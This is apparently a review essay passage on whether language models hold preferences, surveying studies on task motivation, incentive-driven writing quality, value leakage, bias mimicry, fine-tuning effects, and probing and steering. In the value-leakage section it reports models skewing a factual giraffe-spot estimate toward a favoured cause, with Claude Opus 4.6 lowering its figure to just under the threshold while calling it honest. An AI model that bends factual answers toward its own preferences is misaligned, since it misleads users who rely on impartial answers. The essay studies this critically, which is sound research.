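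Strategic games test preferences in a setting closer to action, because each player's choice affects the other's result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences separately from standard one-off decisions and from strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's earnings and about the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both. The lower concern for partners in the games may not mean that the models cared less about them, since a player who expects a partner to cheat may protect itself even if it wants the partner to do well. Still, predictions based on the one-off decisions would have overestimated how generously the models played.

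### Tasks that models say they want to do

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found closer agreement. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they offered the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. Models chose a task more often the further they had rated it above the alternative. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average, but the ratings showed no clear difference when it switched.

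This is good evidence of convergent validity, because the models couldn't see their ratings when they chose. It is weaker evidence that preferences guide action, because Nahum and colleagues stopped each reply after the model announced its choice and before it began the task. The models did the tasks in a separate experiment, where they weren't given a choice between tasks.

In that experiment, models' motivation ratings before a task had a correlation of 0.33 with the overall quality of the result. But the tasks ranged from planning a holiday to counting to a billion. A model that said it wasn't motivated to count to a billion may have been predicting that it would do the job badly. Ratings could then correlate with quality even if motivation had no effect on effort.

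A better test keeps the task the same and changes the reason for doing it well. Nahum and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt, such as a promise of $1,000 for success. Encouraging sentences raised the models' ratings of their own motivation but had mixed effects on their performance. Sentences that called the task meaningless or futile reliably made performance worse. One of these said there was "no point in trying hard", which the model could have taken as permission to do less.

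### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman also kept the task the same in their mock writing competition, but varied what the sponsor would fund. One version of each prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. The outcomes included saving 1,000 people of a certain religion, saving 60 giraffes and passing a climate law. The seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other models compared the texts from the two versions, in both orders.

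Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse. These are the results when ties are left out:

| Text tested | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea to make the greatest effort | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
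| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea made essays about 17 words longer, and the judges also preferred the arguments in those essays. A preferred outcome changed an essay's length by less than one word. The size of the incentive also had no clear effect. When Zhou and Ackerman fitted a line to the win rate against the gap between the two outcomes, the slope was 0.0040 (95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). When they compared ranked outcomes with no outcome, the slope was 0.0047 (−0.0060 to 0.0154).

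These intervals are consistent with a small effect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the model, task and subject, the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The utility gaps ranged from about 0.3 to 4.2 units, so at the upper limit, the win rate would rise by about 12 points from the smallest gap to the largest. The judges also declared more than half of the pairs a tie. But the data rule out an average effect close to that of asking the models to try harder.

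### Did the models believe the offer?

The models may have ignored the incentives because they didn't believe in the sponsor. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first reply is only partly convincing, because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that anyone will fund them. The second is better evidence, though a model may doubt an offer without saying so.

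The models were probably not already writing as well as they could, because pleas for effort produced better texts than a prompt that offered to fund a children's hospital. Preferred outcomes did not improve on that prompt, and letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

The instructions may have weakened the incentives. The prompts told the models to concentrate only on the topic and not mention the sponsor, so a model following those instructions might have disregarded the offer. The plea for effort came after the task, and the outcome came before it. Putting both in the same place would make the comparison fairer. Giving people the same tasks would also help, because nobody knows how much better they would write if a sponsor they had never met offered to save 1,000 strangers instead of one.

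Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that a model's preferences motivate its behaviour elsewhere. That is a fair reading of their experiment. They also suggest that undesirable preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern, but this needs more support. A biased ranking could do harm without any extra effort from the model, for example if a charity asked it which country to help first.

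### Preferences that appear in other answers

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preferences can affect its answers even when users ask it to ignore those preferences. They had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree on a plan asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

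Giving GPT-5.5 a clock reduced the correlation to 0.53. It could have decided in advance that an even number meant the first activity, but it often chose the rule after reading the time. The correlation fell to 0.14 with a simulated coin, which has an obvious rule. Most other models also favoured activities they had rated highly, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not when they could reason at length.

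A correlation of 0.82 shows that ratings predict picks, but it doesn't show how lopsided the picks were. The ratings may also reflect what the model thinks is good for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of that and found that the model's stated preferences usually predicted the picks better than those ratings did, but the two sets were too similar to rule out this explanation.

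In another test, a user asked how many spots all the world's giraffes have and mentioned a bet. Money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began one answer with an estimate of 54 million, then lowered its assumptions several times and finished at 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million. It repeatedly described its estimates as honest.

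Two differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the writing competition. Comparing a good cause with a bad one is a cruder contrast than comparing two outcomes from a model's own ranking, and models did write worse for harmful causes. The giraffe estimate also determines where the money goes, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning. Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment on effort, in which models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

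Researchers could combine the two designs by attaching outcomes from a model's ranking to the two sides of the giraffe bet. If the estimates moved towards whichever outcome the model had ranked higher, the ranking would predict more than the model's answers to forced choices. If the estimates moved only when one side was plainly harmful, a general aversion to harm would be the better explanation.

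## Whether training and internal evidence can decide what choices leave open

The evidence so far consists of what models chose, rated or wrote. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of an agent's behavior would not reveal its preferences if the agent may act irrationally. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument covers any such agent, including a language model whose answer to every possible prompt is known.

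### The same choices fit opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives the value an agent places on each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns those values into actions, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, which is what the agent does in every situation:

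$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy, not the reward function or the planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the rewards and always produce the observed behaviour.

Suppose a model picks Olivia over Margaret every time, in both orders and under every label and wording. At least three explanations fit:

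| What the model values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Olivia more than Margaret | It picks the name it values more |
| Margaret more than Olivia | It picks the name it values less |
| Both equally | It outputs "Olivia" out of habit |

Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is probably right, does not settle what the model values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express an explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation in which the model values Margaret more is about as simple as the one in which it values Olivia more. The habit explanation is among the simplest because it contains almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour, which every explanation must contain. An explanation that treats some choices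 as mistakes must also specify which ones and how large the mistakes are.

Parts of this argument are less secure than the one-line proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the results hold only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. They also conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the habit explanation.

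People routinely attribute preferences to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

### What a better experiment can separate

The controls described earlier can distinguish between some explanations. If a model always picks Olivia when she is listed first, swapping the order shows whether it prefers her or is indifferent and picks whichever option comes first. The same approach works for any cue that a researcher can change without changing the option, such as its label or the length of its name.

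If a model always picks the option listed first, reordering the options cannot show why. The model may be indifferent and fall back on position, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested for the car and the $3,000, or it may value whatever comes first. In either case, it would give the same answer to every version of the question. Researchers treat position as an artefact because they assume that being listed first doesn't make an option more desirable, which is sensible but cannot be confirmed by counting choices.

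Correcting for framing effects requires a more debatable assumption. The invented model recommends an operation 85% of the time when the prompt mentions survival and 25% when it mentions death. The two prompts give the same facts, so at least one of these rates is distorted. But the choices alone can't show whether the survival wording made the rate too high or the death wording made it too low. To estimate the model's undistorted recommendation, a researcher has to assume that one wording is fair or that the undistorted rate lies between the two.

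Armstrong and Mindermann assume that only the agent's behaviour can be observed. With a language model, researchers can also examine its internals, or train it and watch how its choices change. Either kind of evidence might rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot.

### Copying a bias from a story

One theory is that models get their decision biases by copying the people they read about. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this on two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, by describing a fictional experiment to them. Participants could accept or reject six coin-toss bets, each of which won $6 on tails and lost between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version, the participants were loss-averse, and most turned down a bet that would win $6 or lose $5. In the other, they were gain-seeking, and most accepted a bet that would win or lose $6. The models then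 decided on the same six bets.

Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised each set of decisions with a number, $\lambda$, for how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{\text{smallest loss rejected}} + \frac{6}{\text{largest loss accepted}}\right)$$

A player who accepts every bet that is profitable on average, and no others, accepts a loss of $5 and rejects a loss of $6. That gives a $\lambda$ of 1.1, so on this scale 1.1 means no bias. These were the averages:

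| Model | After the loss-averse story | After the gain-seeking story |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.74 | 0.93 to 0.94 |

Qwen seems to have copied the participants bet by bet. In the loss-averse story, half of them accepted a possible loss of $3 and 55% rejected a loss of $4, a cut-off that corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1.75. In the gain-seeking story, most people accepted a loss of $6 and rejected a loss of $7, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.93. ChatGPT's decisions changed much less. After the gain-seeking story they were close to unbiased, as they were in a separate experiment that described no participants.

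Whether the story had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference, although the larger number is much better evidence of how people behave. The models also copied choices that revealed no preference between the options. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would make that choice, because 12 is more than 11. The models still leaned towards Tenits, about as strongly as when they were told that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

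These results show that describing biased people in the prompt is enough to bias a model's answers. They make it plausible that models learned some of their usual biases from similar descriptions in their training text, but they don't test this, because the models' weights never changed. The models may also have taken the story as a hint about the answer the questioner wanted. This is a bigger problem for the experiment with real research abstracts, where the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so a model that became loss-averse after reading an abstract about loss aversion was arguably following instructions.

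The copying was also easy to reduce. When ChatGPT decided on all the bets at once instead of one after another, the story affected only its choice on the bet with equal gains and losses, where the copied bias worked as a tie-breaker.

### Swapping the training data

A direct test of where biases come from has to change the training. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on both its own instruction data and the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds.

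If biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if they came from pretraining, models built on the same pretrained model should. Itzhak and colleagues scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and a loaded one. In the anchoring test, for example, the loaded prompt began with a question about whether the model intended to allocate more than 74% of a budget. The patterns of scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, which points more to pretraining as the source. Results from versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets supported the same conclusion.

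"Pretraining" here also includes differences in size and architecture between OLMo and T5. Not all the biases were visible before fine-tuning. On a test of whether prior beliefs affect the judgement of invalid arguments, OLMo scored 0.00 before its original fine-tuning and 0.53 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. A cautious reading is that the pretrained model influences which biases fine-tuning brings out. The result still counts against the idea that a bias exists only in the prompt, because all the models received the same prompts and their answers differed depending on how developers had built them.

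### Training a model on one group's opinions

Liu and colleagues changed the training data more precisely in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They chose survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and wrote 25 versions of each question they used for training. They then made 11 training sets for each pair of groups, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and taking the rest from the second group.

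Three pretrained models learned from these sets. All of them began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the example answers. Some then went through one or two further stages that rewarded the desired answers or taught the model to favour them over others. Liu and colleagues measured the outcome with an agreement score:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer, and $n_2$ is the same count for the second group. A score of 0.5 means the model matched each group equally often.

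The models exaggerated the mixture of answers in their fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a Democratic agreement score of 0.72 when 60% of the answers in the data were Democratic, and 0.26 when 40% were. The models exaggerated less when they could reason before answering. On questions not covered in training, the scores moved in the same direction but by less.

Reversing the answer options usually reversed the direction in which training had changed the models' answers. This suggests that the models had not absorbed the opinions in the data, though they first appeared to have done so.

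Liu and colleagues reversed the answer options but kept the numbers in their usual places, and they suggest that the models had learned to prefer certain numbers. For example, if Democrats mostly agree with a statement and the options are "1. Agree" and "2. Disagree", training on mostly Democratic answers teaches the model to output "1". After the reversal, "1" means "Disagree", so the same output counts as a Republican answer.

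The models can't simply have learned to give the same answer number to every question. On the religion questions, the first group's usual answer had a higher number than the second group's 67% of the time, so a model that always chose the lower-numbered of those two answers would have an agreement score of 0.33. Llama scored 0.06 after supervised fine-tuning on data with only 10% of its answers from the first group. It must have learned something about which number went with which question, and perhaps some opinions as well.

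### What a change in training can prove

Liu and colleagues changed only the training mixture, so they can be confident that the data caused the change in scores. But the reversed test shows that this doesn't settle what the training changed.

A better causal test would shuffle the options during training, so that the numbers carried no information about either group's opinions. Researchers would then test the model with the options in both orders and ask it to answer in its own words. Only a model that had learned opinions, rather than links between questions and numbers, should express the same opinions throughout. Researchers would also need to know which group the model agreed with before fine-tuning. They couldn't tell in this study because all three models initially picked option 1 on at least 94.9% of the questions.

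Another experiment suggests that the models learned more than numbers. Liu and colleagues used the trained models as teachers for smaller student models, which learned from the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, including maths problems with no options to choose from. The students then leaned slightly towards their teachers' groups. Students of opposite teachers differed by about 1 to 6 percentage points on average, while the teachers differed by 63. The students' opinions were also measured with multiple-choice questions, so it would be worth reversing the options here too.

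Training can also reveal differences between models that make similar choices. Some of the Llama models leaned Democratic after both the first and second stages of training. Others leaned Republican after the first stage, and the second reversed this. Liu and colleagues halved the change that the second stage had made to each model's weights. This flipped 1% of answers in the models that had always leaned Democratic and 59% in those that had switched. Some difference is expected, because undoing half of a reversal moves a model back towards where it started. But when the prompt instead told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, only 2% of answers flipped in the models that had switched, compared with 14% in those that had always leaned Democratic. How stable a preference appears can therefore depend on how it is tested, so a single score can't capture it.

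### Probing and steering

Researchers can also look for a tendency inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers, such as how strongly the model favours an option:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are weights the researcher fits to examples. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the tendency, but the model may not use that information.

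Steering tests whether a pattern has any effect. The researcher picks a direction $v$, which may be the probe's own weights, and adds some amount of it to the hidden state while the model is running:

$$x' = x + c\,v$$

If the model's choices change, the intervention caused the change. A random vector of the same size is a useful control, since any large enough disturbance could alter the output.

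Probing and steering can give different results even for the same idea. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared them on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that predicted best had almost no effect when used for steering. In the Gemma model, one direction that steered well predicted barely better than guessing. So if a probe direction fails to steer, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the information, and a direction that steers well may not be where the model normally stores it.

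### "Men and women" or "women and men"

Word order is a good test case because nobody has much at stake in it. Both "men and women" and "women and men" are correct, but one is more common. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 75 such pairs in eight languages. They calculated the probability six models gave each order, using four different openings, and compared it with how often each order appeared in large collections of web text. The models usually gave the more common order a higher probability, but the size of the difference matched the web text less closely.

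Yang and colleagues then trained a probe on one of the models, Qwen3 4B, to predict how lopsided each phrase's web usage was. They kept all translations of a phrase on the same side of the train/test split, so the probe was never tested on a phrase it had been trained on in another language. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with actual usage. A version that used only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state still reached 0.52.

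Steering with the probe's direction also changed the model's preferences. It tended to weaken the model's existing preference rather than favour one fixed order. In Turkish, where the model favoured "women and men", steering made "men and women" more likely.

Behaviour, probing and steering all point to a tendency within the model, though the steering evidence is weaker than it looks. Adding a large amount of the direction flattened preferences across many phrases, but for "men and women", subtracting it also weakened the preference. If the direction represented the strength of a preference, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. A general disturbance could explain why both weakened the preference, and steering with random directions would test for that.

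Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only that the tendency comes from the model's own processing and not from the layout of a question, which doesn't make it a preference. If an English speaker always says "salt and pepper", her habit has a cause in her brain, and a neuroscientist might one day be able to reverse it, but she doesn't value salt coming first.

### Steering a choice between tasks

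In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to choices that look more like expressions of value. They had models choose which of two tasks to complete, with tasks including maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests. Following Mazeika and colleagues, they used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's hidden state at the end of the task description.

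On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. They were nearly as good for topics left out of the probe's training. A probe might do this only by recognising features of a task, such as whether it is harmful. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained another probe on a separate model that represents only the content of a text, and that probe predicted the utilities less well.

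To steer the model, they added the probe's direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. In Gemma, the chance of picking the favoured task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering towards it. They ran every pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose which range of strengths to report after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice. The effect is much clearer than the one on word order, although the steering evidence comes from only one model.

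Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction tracks a task's content or the model's evaluation of it. When Gemma had its usual persona as a helpful assistant, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones along the direction in its hidden states. When the prompt told it to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored higher. The tasks themselves were the same, and the probe based on content alone still scored the harmless ones higher. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, which they call an evaluative representation.

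The same direction also steered the other characters' choices, but it predicted some characters' preferences better than others. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil character's utilities. Those utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so if the direction had represented only what the assistant liked, its scores should have correlated negatively with them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences shared by all the characters. Their results fit the view that a model has several sets of preferences and the context determines which it acts on.

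The direction may instead represent how well a task suits the character the model is playing. That would also explain why it separates true statements from false ones, since a helpful assistant is supposed to tell the truth. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character choose a task that goes against its own description. But steering any quantity that decides the choice would have this effect, whether the quantity represented liking, suitability or which task to do next. Raising an option's score would also change the choices of the program described earlier that counts cheerful words, even though that program doesn't want anything.

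This kind of evidence helps with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. If a model scores both options and the scores decide its choice, it isn't merely repeating an answer out of habit. To rule out the possibility that the model values Margaret more but picks the name it values less, a researcher still has to assume that whatever makes the model more likely to pick an option is the value it places on that option. Most people would accept this assumption. Claiming that the model wants the option, the strongest sense of "preference", also requires a theory of wanting, which neither probing nor steering can supply.
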